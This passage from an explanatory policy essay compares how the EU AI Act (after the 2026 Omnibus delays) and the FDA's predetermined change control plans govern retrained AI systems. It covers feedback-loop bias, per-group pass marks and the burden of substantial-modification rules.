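The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15(4), from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason was the late arrival of technical standards. The Omnibus also dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

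Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. If the hypothetical vendor released its tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. The European Union regulation doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

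A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Nannini and colleagues report that the planned standards on bias (prEN 18283) and on accuracy and robustness were still confidential working drafts in early 2026. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year and had shortened their procedures for the most delayed drafts. Until the standards are officially recognised, each provider has to work out for itself how to show that it has dealt with a feedback loop.

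### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on agreeing changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again each time. Other significant changes may need a new application.

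Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the maker should describe each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same update. The maker should also provide a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the new version, including the results the model must achieve before release. An impact assessment should cover the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

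Under the guidance, makers should use data that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and should assess the risk of unintended bias. The guidance sets no maximum gap between groups. The maker proposes the pass marks, and the FDA decides whether to accept them.

Suppose a device detects 90.6% of skin cancers in patients with light skin and 85% in patients with dark skin, who make up a tenth of the cases. After retraining, it detects 93.6% and 78%. The overall rate rises from 90% to 92%, so the update could meet a plan's overall pass mark even though it makes the device worse for patients with dark skin. The plan therefore has to set a pass mark for each group and require enough cases from each. With only 100 cancers in patients with dark skin, the margin of error around the 78% would be about eight percentage points.

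The main advantage over the EU's approach to recruitment tools is that someone other than the developer examines the plan before release. But advance approval doesn't remove selective feedback. If doctors take biopsies only from patients the device flags, neither the retraining data nor the test data will include the cancers it misses.

### Too vague to test, too costly to change

Critics can fault Article 15(4) as too weak or too obstructive. It doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is allowed, and the terms "as far as possible" and "appropriate" leave much to the provider's judgment. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) accepts that a law for every kind of AI has to be general, but argues that Article 15 therefore needs detailed supplementary standards.

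The credit agents are an example of how much room the wording of Article 15 leaves. To address the article, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* tests whether each proposed change makes the agent's performance worse. It reports that no bad change got through, but calls this a weak test. It also says the design cannot monitor bias, because the test data contain no protected characteristics. A less candid provider could present the same kind of accuracy test as proof that it had controlled biased feedback. If the provider assesses its own system, nobody outside the company has to check that claim before release.

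A fixed limit for all systems would also cause problems, because measures of fairness can conflict, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. The law could more reasonably require each provider to state which measure it uses, what limit it sets and what evidence it has about the people its system rejects. An outsider could then check whether the provider had kept to its stated measure and limit.

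The opposite complaint is that the Act makes it burdensome to improve a system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a substantial modification legally creates a new system, whose provider must complete a new assessment and wait for new certificates. A recruitment vendor that assesses its own system would have a shorter wait but would still have to repeat the assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes corrective actions prompted by monitoring among the changes that can affect a system's conformity.

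If the vendor discovers a bias in the ninth month and wants to add an uncertainty bonus that was not in its plan, it may need a new assessment, even though the planned monthly retraining, which may have caused the bias, needs none. The legal definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, and it is unclear whether that includes improvements. A major redesign to make an older, exempt tool fairer could also bring it under the full set of duties for the first time.

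A vendor can avoid much of this by including possible corrections in its original plan, such as random checks, exploration or different weights for past cases, with a test for each. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to describe bias corrections planned but not yet introduced. Some useful updates will still be delayed because nobody thought of them when the plan was written. But corrections need testing too, since the bias in Amsterdam's model reversed after the model was reweighted.
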